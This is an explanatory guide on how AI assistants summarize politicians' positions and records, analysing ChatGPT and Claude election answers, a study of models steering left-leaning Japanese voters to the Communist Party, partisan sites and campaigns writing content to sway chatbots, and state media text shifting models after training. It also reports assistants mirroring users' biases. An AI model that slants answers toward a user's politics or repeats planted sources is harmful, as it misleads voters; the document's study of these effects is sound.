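# How AI assistants should summarize a public figure's stated positions and recorded actions

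## What a question about someone's views asks for

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what a senator thinks of immigration, how a governor handled crime, or whether a chief executive wants regulation. To answer, the assistant has to condense years of speeches, votes, news stories and attacks into a few sentences. The evidence that matters most is the person's stated positions and recorded actions. A stated position is what the person has said or written about the issue, in a source with a date. A recorded action is something the person did that a reliable record documents, such as a vote, a signature, an appointment or a company decision. An answer can sound promotional if it uses only stated positions, or accusatory if it picks out the damaging actions.

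### Two answers about Roy Cooper

Roy Cooper, a Democrat and former two-term governor of North Carolina, beat the Republican Michael Whatley in the state's 2026 U.S. Senate election, according to CBS News' *Roy Cooper wins North Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). About six months before the vote, a reporter for the news outlet NOTUS asked ChatGPT about him.

The reporter first asked ChatGPT about Cooper's record on crime. ChatGPT replied that the record "draws sharp partisan divides". It said critics call him soft on crime because he commuted death sentences, and also fault him for "supporting bail reform, and facilitating early prisoner releases linked to subsequent murders", while supporters point to overcrowding during the pandemic and to rehabilitation. The reporter also asked whether moderate Republicans should support him. ChatGPT answered that Cooper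 "projects a moderate image through calm rhetoric" and bipartisan deals such as Medicaid expansion, but that his record is liberal on social issues, gun control and criminal justice. It called him "a poor fit" for moderate Republicans who want fiscal conservatism or law and order.

| | Cooper's record on crime | Whether moderate Republicans should support him |
|---|---|---|
| What Cooper said | Nothing, unless "supporting bail reform" refers to speeches | "Calm rhetoric", with no quotation or date |
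| What Cooper did | Commutations, early prisoner releases | Medicaid expansion; unnamed liberal policies in three areas |
| What others say | "Soft-on-crime" (critics); overcrowding and rehabilitation (supporters) | Nothing credited to anyone |
| ChatGPT's own judgment | The record divides the parties | The moderation is an "image"; Cooper is "a poor fit" |

The first answer is more careful because it attributes the label "soft-on-crime" to critics. But the reporter asked about Cooper's record, and the answer describes a dispute over it. Cooper's actions appear only as items on his critics' list, without dates, and a reader cannot tell whether the link to murders is an established fact or part of the accusation.

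The phrase "facilitating early prisoner releases" leaves out what Cooper's administration did, how well the accusations against it are supported, and how his campaign responded. The administration signed a settlement with the NAACP, a civil rights organization, on 25 February 2021. PolitiFact describes the settlement as authorizing the early release or transition of 3,500 prisoners during the pandemic. Republicans tied it to the killing of Iryna Zarutska, but the suspect in that case had left prison five months before the administration signed. Another accusation, that the released prisoners went on to reoffend, has some support. Police rearrested hundreds of them on new charges within two years, according to Fox News' *Former Dem gov in hot seat for ‘complete failure’*, which also carried the Cooper campaign's reply that he had fought the releases in court. The Assembly, a North Carolina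 outlet, cited a report that put the group's rate of reoffending slightly above that of prisoners who left under normal procedures the same year.

The second answer misclassifies Medicaid expansion. The expansion became law, so it is as much a part of Cooper's record as anything he did on guns, but ChatGPT put it under "image" and used "record" only for the liberal policies. The verb "projects" then implies that his moderation is a performance, which nothing in the answer supports. Sorting the same facts the other way, with Medicaid expansion as the record and the rest as campaign talk, would produce a flattering portrait with no better support.

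### Four kinds of content

The rows of the table, with one refinement, apply to any answer about someone's views. Such an answer can contain what the person said, what the person did, what others say about either, and what the writer infers the person believes. (ChatGPT's "poor fit" goes beyond inference, because it is advice to a voter based on one.) These should be kept separate because a reader would check each one differently. A reader can check a senator's statement against a transcript and her vote against a roll call. For a critic's charge, the reader has to check both whether the critic made it and whether it is true. An inference can't be looked up in a document, so the reader can only check the evidence the writer drew it from.

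Some common verbs, such as "support," don't distinguish what a politician has said from what she has done. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with ChatGPT and brought up immigration. ChatGPT told him that Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, "has supported" stronger border enforcement, funding for the immigration agencies, the Laken Riley Act and the Trump administration's border policies. Supporting an act of Congress might mean voting for it, sponsoring it or praising it on television. The list probably mixes statements with actions, and the voter had no way to tell them apart.

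ChatGPT handled Capito's opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, better. It had found less detailed material from her on immigration and told the voter that it had therefore avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". Guessing a candidate's views from her party is also an inference, and often a correct one, but a reader who saw the guess in a list of positions would think she had said it.

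Mistakes about belief are the hardest to notice, because nobody can observe what another person believes. People can observe only what a politician says and does, and he may say something because it polls well or vote for a bill in exchange for help with another one. The Cooper settlement might suggest that he thought the state held too many people in prison, or that he thought it would lose the lawsuit. His campaign's statement that he fought the releases in court supports the second explanation, although a campaign has its own reasons for saying so. The fact that he signed is not enough to show which explanation is right. An assistant that writes "Cooper believes in early release" is therefore drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the reported fact that he agreed to a settlement.

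Inferences about belief range from nearly certain to hardly better than a guess. If a senator has argued and voted for lower taxes for thirty years, saying "she believes in lower taxes" misleads no one. But "X believes Y" has the same form when the evidence is weak, so readers cannot tell how strong the inference is unless the answer also gives the words and actions behind it. An assistant should not refuse to infer beliefs altogether, because users sometimes want an inference.

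Users do ask directly about a public figure's inner states. NOTUS told Anthropic's assistant, Claude, "I care about affordability", and asked which potential presidential candidate cared about it most. Claude spent the most time on Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and wrote that his state has the most homeless people in the country "despite massive spending". That outcome bears on how well Newsom governed, but it is very weak evidence of how much he cares about affordability.

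### Three readings of the question

"What are X's views on Y?" looks like a single question, but people use it to ask for at least three things.

1. They may want X's stated positions, meaning what X says about Y in public.
2. They may want the position that X's conduct reveals, whatever X says.
3. They may want help in judging X, usually because they have to decide whether to vote for, work for or trust the person.

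A correct answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. For example, a student who has to summarize a candidate's platform has little use for a review of her voting record, and a voter who suspects that the platform is empty learns nothing from hearing it again.

Users ask chatbots for positions, facts and advice. In October 2026, the polling organization Pew Research Center asked Americans what they had used chatbots for in connection with that year's elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that among those who had used them for this, 76% had looked for candidates' positions and 65% for information on candidates' lives and careers. Another 71% had checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to choose. The group had only 427 people, so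 the margin of error was 5.7 points. Respondents could name several purposes, and the totals mean that many of the same people wanted positions, facts and advice, quite possibly in one conversation.

A user's wording is the first clue to what they want to know. "What does she say about", "what is his platform on" and "has she taken a position on" suggest an interest in stated positions, while "record", "voted", "actually" and "where does he really stand" suggest an interest in conduct. Users who write "should I", "is she good on" or "who is best for" are asking for a judgment. The word "views" alone weakly suggests stated positions.

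Context can override the wording. If a user has just pasted a campaign advertisement, a question about the candidate's views is probably a request to check the advertisement. If the public figure has never held office, there may be little conduct to report, and the assistant should say so. Earlier messages also show how much detail the user wants. The West Virginia voter had asked only to "touch on" immigration, and when he repeated this, ChatGPT admitted that it had turned his request "into an immigration policy seminar".

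Assistants often resist the third reading, a request for judgment, until the user supplies a standard to judge by. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a story first published in The New York Times, a Georgia Republican asks ChatGPT which primary candidate is the most libertarian. ChatGPT resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state. His rewording turned a request for judgment into a question about conduct. Claude first declined to tell a Democrat in Los Angeles whom to vote for, but after she asked for progressive groups' recommendations and for strategic options, it advised a vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

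Following the user this closely is risky. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, warned in the same story that assistants tend to mirror users' biases and to frame candidates' views from the voter's own perspective. An assistant can reasonably use a user's politics to choose which issues to cover, but a supporter and an opponent of Senator Capito who both ask for her record on immigration should get the same votes.

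When the signs conflict about what the user wants, the assistant can ask, though this is often not worth the trouble for a short question. It can also answer the most likely reading and make clear which one it chose, for instance by opening with "In her public statements" or "Judging by her votes". A user who wanted something else then knows what to ask next.

### How an assistant arrives at its answer

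An assistant draws on its training, its instructions and, in most cases, a search. Developers first train a language model on a fixed body of text with a cutoff date, so the model has no information about later events. They then train it further to answer in the manner they want. As part of this stage, Anthropic rewards answers that reflect a chosen set of values and traits, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The company also gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation. Anthropic found that the system prompt can make "a substantial difference" to Claude's responses but warned that the method is not foolproof.

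In retrieval, the assistant searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Cooper's case shows why this is needed. He settled the prison lawsuit in 2021, but Fox News Digital did not report a connection to the Zarutska case until February 2026. The training data of a model with a 2025 cutoff might include the settlement but would not include that dispute. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic asked two of its models more than 600 questions about the midterm elections, and they searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Its sample questions were like "who is running?", which obviously require current information. The rate could be lower for questions about a long-serving senator's views, which may look answerable from memory. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT, which can search the web and link to its sources.

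The search results depend on what material is available. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, expects current tools to favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media. Some campaigns and political groups already write web material with assistants in mind.

The same question can produce different answers each time it is asked. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) lists several causes, including built-in randomness, changing web pages, unannounced changes to models and their instructions, and memory features that carry details about the user from one conversation to the next. The Cooper answers are therefore two samples, and another reporter might have received fairer or worse ones.

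### How many people ask

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) gives the best current figure for this use, 8% of U.S. adults, from Pew's survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. About half of all adults use chatbots for some purpose, and a June report found that about a quarter use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026).

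Polls about intentions gave higher numbers. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of U.S. voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a figure of 15% for learning about candidates, from a poll of 1,892 registered voters on 5–10 May. Caucus AI makes a tool that tracks what chatbots tell voters, so it has no obvious motive to understate their use. The gap is wide enough that both numbers are weak forecasts. Pew asked people what they were already doing, which is easier to answer accurately.

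Surveys that ask broader questions find more users. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), with results from 1,000 U.S. adults dated 29 April, found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so a large minority sometimes do. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reported Gallup polling from May in which only 7% of U.S. adults relied on AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for news and information. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that this share has risen since 2025, and that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. Figures from outside the United States are scarcer and older. Metaxa and Engler put use at 13% of eligible British voters in the week before the 2024 election.

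Far more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, December 2026) reported that 77% of U.S. adults see such summaries at least sometimes, and in the May poll 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Nobody has measured how many of those searches produce a summary. When one does appear, the system may have had very little context. Someone who searches for "Roy Cooper crime" supplies no verb and no earlier conversation, and could want any of the three readings.

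## Finding the evidence and checking who supplied it

An assistant needs at least three searches to answer a question about someone's views: one for dated statements by the person, one for official records of what the person did, and one for independent reporting that connects the two. Each search needs its own wording because the three kinds of pages have few words in common.

### The three searches

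The assistant should first search for primary statements, meaning the person's own words where they first appeared, such as a speech transcript, an interview or the issues page of a campaign site. The date matters almost as much as the words, because politicians change their minds and campaigns rewrite their pages without announcing it. If a page is undated, the assistant should look for an archived copy or at least give the day it read the page.

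The second search is for conduct, and the query should name an event. Searching for "Laken Riley Act Senate roll call" should show how every senator voted, and ChatGPT could then have replaced its vague "has supported" for Senator Capito with her vote and its date. Governors don't vote on bills, so useful search terms for Cooper are "vetoed", "signed", "commuted" and "settlement", plus the name of the bill or lawsuit. For a chief executive, the assistant should check company filings, lobbying disclosures and records of political donations.

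Often the assistant doesn't know which events to look for. News stories and attack ads can supply leads, but a search that starts from the ads will find only the votes that the attackers picked. It is fairer to choose the issue and the period first, list every recorded action within them, and only then compare the list with the person's words. The list includes actions that agree with those words as well as actions that don't.

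Official records are also hard to interpret without help. A senator may vote against a bill because of one clause, or vote against something she favours for procedural reasons. The third search is for a reporter or researcher who has already explained the record. In Cooper's case, the settlement shows what his administration agreed to, but to judge the accusations about it, readers need facts that came from later reporting, such as when the Zarutska suspect left prison.

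### Why one search tends to find the person's own material

A search for "Capito's views on immigration" favours pages that contain those words or close equivalents. Campaign sites have issues pages with nearly that title, and profiles and speeches also match well. A roll call matches poorly because it lists a bill number, a date and a hundred surnames, without the word "views" and possibly without "immigration". Many official records are also in databases that have to be searched through a form, and general search engines index these poorly.

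Paywalls make the imbalance worse, because a candidate's own page is always free. Run For Something, a progressive group that recruits and endorses candidates, monitors what chatbots tell voters. Its chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, explained in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* that paywalled news articles can rank high on Google but rarely get into chatbots' answers.

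An assistant may also rely only on what candidates say about themselves because repeating their claims looks neutral. Andrew Hall, who studies politics and AI at Stanford, asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional race and described the result in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. The model declined to recommend anyone and offered to compare positions. If a candidate said he cared about affordability, the model reported that he did, without checking his votes, his donors or what economists made of his proposals. This was one conversation with one model, but a separate search for conduct would fill that gap.

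### The Communist Party of Japan

Hall had come to the subject through an experiment on Japan's snap election of 8 February 2026. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) invented 36,300 voter profiles and had five AI models advise them during the last week of the campaign. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and the older GPT-4o Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web.

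Each profile included the voter's gender, one of eleven regions, and an urban or rural home. Of every 25 profiles, 24 also included one of twelve issues as the voter's most important, with a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it. The model's instructions were to search the web, check the latest news and choose one of eleven parties for the proportional ballot, on which people vote for a party instead of a person.

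When the voter gave no opinion, four of the five models chose the Japanese Communist Party less than 2% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini chose it 7.3% of the time. Three of the five chose the governing Liberal Democratic Party 41% to 50% of the time. Adding a single left-leaning opinion, opposition to amending the constitution, raised the probability of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning opinions on defence spending raised it by 58 to 87 points, but wanting a lower consumption tax barely changed it.

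Other parties would have suited these voters just as well, because on every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, took the same one. The recommendations were an even worse fit on China. When the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun asked all the parties whether they wanted stronger relations with China, the Communists answered "neither" and the Social Democrats said they did. Yet GPT-5 Mini was 60 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communists to a voter who wanted cooperation with China than to a voter with no stated opinion, and Gemini was 42 points more likely. The other three models' recommendations hardly changed.

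Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (Red Flag), on a fully open website, while major Japanese news outlets try to keep AI companies out with robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated crawlers should not visit. The party's domain was among the five most cited by four of the five models. The fifth, Gemini, almost never gave links. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations. The models nearly always recognized newspapers and broadcasters, but they also labelled some party pages as news. The researchers concede that this label is not clearly a mistake for *Akahata*, because it has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news stories.

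This explanation is plausible, but the study's data suggest it is incomplete. Newspapers were still the main source in 48% of answers from the web-only Grok and 41% from the other Grok version, and the web-only Grok cited the business daily Nikkei more than any other site. Yet both versions produced some of the largest shifts toward the Communists. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party sites, which were the main source in 42% of its answers, but its shift was smaller than the web-only Grok's on most issues.

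When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment in March with search turned off, the effect became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but persisted in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. They then tested four stronger models, in which a left-leaning opinion raised the Communist share by 39 to 60 points with search on. With search off, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost every time. Retrieval therefore seems to account for part of the effect in some models. The rest must come from training, perhaps because the training data included the same open party pages or because the models associate "left" in Japan with its best-known left-wing party.

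Whichever cause matters more, *Akahata* is an excellent source for what the Communist Party says but a partisan one for what a Liberal Democratic minister did. An assistant that labels it only as "news" will miss that difference. The researchers also warn that if more newspapers block crawlers, the material left for assistants will become more partisan.

### Partisan sites that look like news

*Akahata* is published on the party's own domain, but other publishers hide their politics by naming their sites after towns. Metric Media, one of the largest networks, created an estimated 1,200 supposedly local news sites and used them to promote right-wing candidates and attack their opponents, according to Interlochen Public Radio (2026). Journalists call such sites "pink slime". The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters* describes a similar campaign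 by The American Independent, a progressive outlet, before Virginia's 2021 election for governor. Researchers at NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that a law firm run by a Democratic elections lawyer had set up a related nonprofit five days before a new batch of sites appeared.

These networks were built to reach people, and the sources above don't establish how often assistants cite them. The Washington Post tested how often assistants cite a newer site, the Ballot Brief. In the results quoted by Werdmuller (2026) in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man runs the site and produces it with AI, and Werdmuller describes it as designed to influence chatbots. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but by the Post's second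 round of tests it also often linked to the Ballot Brief.

The percentages measure citations, not how many answers were wrong or slanted, and a site with an agenda can still list the candidates correctly. But they show that a single operator with no reputation to lose became a regular source within one election season. Claude's results also changed between the two rounds, so a developer who checks an assistant's sources in the summer can't assume they will be the same in the autumn.

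Assistants are poor at noticing such problems. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reviewed published research and concluded that chatbots cannot reliably tell a Reuters report from a content farm's rewrite of it, and that they often cite syndicated or AI-summarized copies instead of the original. A copy may drop the date, the byline or the reply from the politician's office. Testing companies have started to count bad sourcing as an error in itself. Forum AI marks election answers down for poor source selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The faults it counts include citations to foreign state-controlled outlets, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*.

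### State media in the training data

Even an assistant that avoids such outlets when it searches may have learned from their text in training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, July 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state-coordinated news from the web into training data and then into answers. They searched CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, for documents that shared distinctive wording with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached nearly a quarter.

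Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. The rest had spread through reposts, apps and ordinary web pages, where nothing marked the text as the government's, so blocking official websites would not have removed most of these documents.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a small open model, on it. After 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to Chinese-language political questions in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original. In one example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the original model called China autocratic and the retrained model called it democratic. The researchers advise caution about this result because recent training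 text influences a model more than text from early in training.

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers asked them the same questions in Chinese and in English and had nine people judge the answers without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they found no difference between the languages. Across 37 countries, models described governments with tight control of the media more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This last result is a correlation, and languages differ in many ways besides censorship, but it fits the Chinese experiments. The pattern held when the researchers repeated their tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots, though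 they expect some to try.

Some of these questions were about political leaders, so the finding applies directly to summaries of public figures. An assistant asked in Vietnamese about a Vietnamese leader should search in at least one other language and look for reporting from outside the country. It shouldn't treat the English version as neutral, because the study measured the difference between two answers, which doesn't show how far either one is from the truth.

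### Writing for the assistants

Campaigns and political groups have begun deliberately writing and placing web material so that AI assistants will use it in their answers, a practice called answer-engine optimization. State media seem to have gotten their material into such answers by accident. Operatives told NOTUS that a candidate's website should state background and positions in direct, plain sentences, and that the campaign should publish the same information on many platforms, because they believe Gemini relies more on YouTube and Grok more on X. Wikipedia also matters a good deal, but campaigns find it harder to edit.

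American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group, uses the technique to attack Republican candidates. It collects files of damaging material about them, known as opposition research, and in 2025 it began a serious effort to publish these files in an easily searchable form. Its vice president, Kelsie Taggart, said the group wants voters to get "the correct information". The files may well be accurate, but the group chooses what goes into them, and an assistant that summarizes one will reproduce that selection even if it checks every fact.

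Two other tools monitor assistants' answers. The chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built Caucus AI, which sends Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT questions about candidates and elections in each state, stores the replies and lists the sources behind them. Run For Something built CampSight after trying to find out what information ChatGPT gave about the roughly 400 candidates the group had endorsed. Campaigns use CampSight to see what is missing from assistants' answers, and many now replace short policy blurbs with detailed positions and pages of questions and answers. WTOP reports that this language then appears in chatbots' replies.

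Optimization can therefore make an answer about a politician more flattering or more hostile, and the user's wording may determine which. "What is her plan for housing?" resembles a heading on her own site, while "What is wrong with her record on housing?" resembles a heading in an opponent's file. An assistant that searches only with the user's own words could give two voters different accounts of the same politician.

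How well any of this works is uncertain. Pat Dennis, the president of American Bridge, told NOTUS in the spring that "nobody has written that playbook yet", and the people who report success tend to have a tool or strategy to promote. The Ballot Brief's citation rates are better evidence, because journalists measured them. Most groups that speak openly about their work are Democratic or progressive, but this may only reflect who was willing to talk. A spokesperson for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee said campaigns that ignore chatbots risk falling behind.

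Candidates have good reason to write for assistants. Haines found that chatbots' answers completely left out some legitimate candidates in large statewide races. For a school board candidate whom no newspaper has covered, a clear page may be the only thing that stops an assistant from leaving her out or guessing her positions from her party. A fuller page might also have helped Capito's opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. An updated page can correct an assistant that still repeats a position a candidate has dropped.

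This argument holds for stated positions, on which the candidate is the best authority, but not for conduct. A page that says "I have always fought for lower rents" is evidence of a stated position but adds nothing to the record of what the candidate did. Campaigns with more staff will also write more pages, so the gap between well-known and little-known candidates might close less than Haines hopes.

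Hall suggests a remedy that depends less on each campaign's effort. In several European countries, nonpartisan organizations ask every party the same policy questions and publish the answers so voters can compare them. Germany's version, the Wahl-O-Mat, had more than 21 million users in 2021. According to Free Systems, Hall proposes that election commissions or similar bodies publish such data in a format that assistants can read directly. An assistant would then have comparable statements from every party, including the obscure ones, but would still have to look up what each party had done.

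### Checking a source

Before using a page in an answer, the assistant should find out who wrote it. If the text was copied from elsewhere, the assistant should trace it to the original. Five articles that repeat one press release count as one source, and an AI-written encyclopedia such as xAI's Grokipedia is only as reliable as the pages it draws on. If a site names no editor or owner, the assistant should look for its claims in other sources.

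The assistant should then check who funded the source. This may be listed in a disclosure statement, a campaign-finance report or, as with the Democratic-aligned sites, the papers that set up a nonprofit. Funding doesn't make a claim false. Hall discloses that he advises Meta and Forum AI, for example, and that doesn't make his Japanese data less reliable. But a reader would want to know that a damning file on a Republican came from a group that works to defeat Republicans, and the assistant can mention this in half a sentence.

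Whether a source is primary depends on the claim, and the same page can be primary for one claim and hearsay for another.

| Source | Primary for | Needs another source for |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's issues page | What the candidate says now | What the candidate did, or said earlier |
| Roll call | How each member voted | Why they voted that way |
| Signed settlement | What the parties agreed to | What happened afterwards |
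| Party newspaper | The party's positions | The conduct of its opponents |
| Opposition research file | What opponents allege | Whether the allegation is true and complete |

Finally, the assistant should check what kind of source is missing from the pages it has found. If they all come from the candidate, it still needs to search for records of what the candidate did. If they all come from opponents, it needs the official record and the person's own account. For example, Cooper's campaign says he fought the prisoner releases in court. The campaign's statement is primary evidence of how he defends his record, and Fox News' report of it is a fair secondary source, but neither can establish what his lawyers argued. The assistant needs the court filings for that, and if it can't find them, it should attribute the claim to the campaign.

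## Comparing what a person said with what they did

After finding a dated statement and an official record of an action, an assistant still has to decide whether the two conflict. What looks like hypocrisy often involves different policies or a decision that someone else made. An assistant can just as easily make the opposite mistake and let a politician's office explain away a real conflict.

### Five tests for a contradiction

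A statement and an action should pass all of these tests before an assistant calls them a contradiction:

1. They concern the same issue. A senator who praises border security and then votes against a border bill has contradicted herself only if her statement covered what that bill would do.
2. Their dates are compatible. A vote in 2009 can't contradict a speech from 2019, although the pair may show a change of mind.
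3. The person had real control over the outcome. A senator controls her own vote but not whether the bill passes, and a governor can veto a bill but not a court order.
4. The assistant knows the alternative. A vote is a choice between a proposal and whatever would happen without it, so the assistant has to find out which option fitted the stated position better.
5. A reliable record exists for both halves, meaning the exact words with their date as well as the action.

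A vote against a candidate does not necessarily show support for the opponent. In January 2023, a group of conservative Republicans in the U.S. House repeatedly voted against making their own party's leader, Kevin McCarthy, the Speaker. In *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, Fowler and Lewis (2026) presume that these Republicans preferred McCarthy to the Democratic candidate, Hakeem Jeffries, and wanted to show their dissatisfaction with the party establishment. Someone who saw only the vote totals might think they had moved toward Jeffries.

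If a pair fails a test, the assistant can still report both facts with their dates, as long as it doesn't call them a contradiction. How much space to give them is a separate decision.

### Other explanations for a mismatch

A statement and an action can pass all five tests and still have a better explanation than dishonesty. Each explanation needs its own evidence, because a politician's later account of why she acted is only another stated position.

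| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Change of mind | A dated statement of the new position, ideally from before the action |
| Compromise | An earlier proposal closer to the stated position, and something gained in exchange |
| Party discipline | A nearly unanimous party vote, and earlier dissent by the person |
| Bundled bill | The bill's other provisions, and what the person objected to at the time |
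| Procedural vote | The wording of the motion, and the person's vote on final passage |
| Legal limits | The ruling, treaty or statute that blocked the promised action |
| Failure despite effort | Bills introduced, money requested, vetoes, lawsuits |

Before the May 2022 election, Australia's Labor Party promised to keep tax cuts that the previous government had already legislated, including one that mainly benefited higher earners. In January 2024, the Labor government announced that it would roughly halve the benefit for those earners and give the savings to people on lower and middle incomes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said economic circumstances had changed, citing the after-effects of the pandemic and energy prices during the war in Ukraine. An assistant can fairly call this a broken promise, because the government could have left the law alone. It should also include Albanese's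 reason, which he gave openly when he changed the policy.

Two opponents can cast the same vote on a bundled bill for opposite reasons. In January 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was the only Democrat to vote with 183 Republicans against a House bill to reopen the government. She objected that the bill funded Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to The Hill's *Is AOC the most conservative Democrat in Congress?* An answer that reported only her vote would suggest that she wanted the government to stay closed.

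Procedural votes, which decide how or when the chamber will consider a bill, need similar care. A member may vote with her party on the procedure but against her party on the bill itself. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2023) cites research that links procedural votes in the House to party affiliation and to what else is on that day's schedule. Elections and conflicts between what constituents and party leaders want also matter in votes on final passage. If an attack ad cites a vote "to block" a bill, the vote may have been procedural, and the roll call's title will usually show whether it was.

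A promise may still be open to criticism when legal limits help explain why a politician didn't keep it. Britain's Conservatives pledged to cut annual net migration to the "tens of thousands". *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) describes the obstacles they faced in office, including the European Union's rules on free movement, employers who relied on migrant workers, and an unstable economy. The government didn't control migration from the EU, so high numbers don't prove that it secretly wanted them. But a summary can fairly mention that the free-movement rules already existed when the party made the pledge.

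### How often parties keep their promises

The best comparative evidence suggests that governments keep most of their promises, at least in part, so an assistant has little reason to start from suspicion. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards. Parties that held executive office at least partially fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, in some cases well above 80%. In the United States, the president's party averaged over 60%.

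The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that someone could later check. The phrase "we support" was firm enough if something testable followed, but "we support fair treatment for all" didn't qualify. They then consulted laws, decrees and budget data to decide whether the party had fulfilled each pledge fully, partly or not at all. A party that promised to cut a tax from 25% to 20% but cut it only to 23% would have partly fulfilled its pledge.

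Parties that shared power were much less likely to fulfil their pledges. A 2016 manuscript of the article by Thomson and colleagues, which used a slightly smaller data set, reports that British governing parties, which all governed alone, at least partially fulfilled 86% of their pledges. The figure was 87% for Sweden's single-party minority governments and 68% for its majority coalition. Governing in a coalition reduced the odds of fulfilment by about two thirds or more compared with governing alone with a majority. The Dutch coalition of 1994 shows why. Labour had promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, and its Liberal partners had promised to freeze them. Labour got part of what it wanted and the Liberals' pledge failed, but we can infer little from that about how sincerely the Liberals had made it.

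How much control a politician had over an outcome matters for praise as well as blame. In Germany, 45% of the opposition parties' pledges were at least partially fulfilled, often because a governing party had promised something similar or because any government would have done it. A politician who takes credit for a fulfilled pledge may therefore have had nothing to do with it.

The manuscript also shows that such comparisons tend to go wrong in identifying what was promised. Nine researchers read part of the same Canadian manifesto, and the pledges any two of them found overlapped by an average of only 74%. When seven researchers judged whether 40 pledges had been fulfilled, pairs of them agreed 93% of the time. The second task was easier because a specialist on each country had already collected the evidence. Still, an assistant should take at least as much care over what the person promised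 as over what happened next.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well governments keep their promises, because they count partial fulfilment and give every pledge the same weight. The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* describes a study of the Conservatives' 2017 manifesto, which found that the pledges voters thought more important were less likely to be fulfilled. For example, the government kept a promise to make maps of school buildings available to parents but missed its migration target. A party's overall fulfilment rate also doesn't show whether a particular politician kept a particular promise.

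More recent work has looked at other limits on control. In their book, Thomson and Schneider find that governing parties keep a smaller share of their promises in countries more exposed to the world economy. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* reports that parties in Quebec keep fewer promises than Canada's federal parties, partly because the province shares powers and money with the federal government. American governors are in a similar position, so an assistant shouldn't hold them to the same standard as a prime minister with a majority.

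Voters don't always accept such excuses. In a U.S. survey experiment, Thomson and Schneider found that respondents punished politicians who broke a promise even when the researchers explained the international constraints. In *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments*, Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues (2025) found that voters in Finland and Germany were more tolerant when a coalition had created the obstacle. The studies tested different obstacles in different countries, so both findings may be correct. An assistant should report the constraint and let readers decide how much it excuses the politician.

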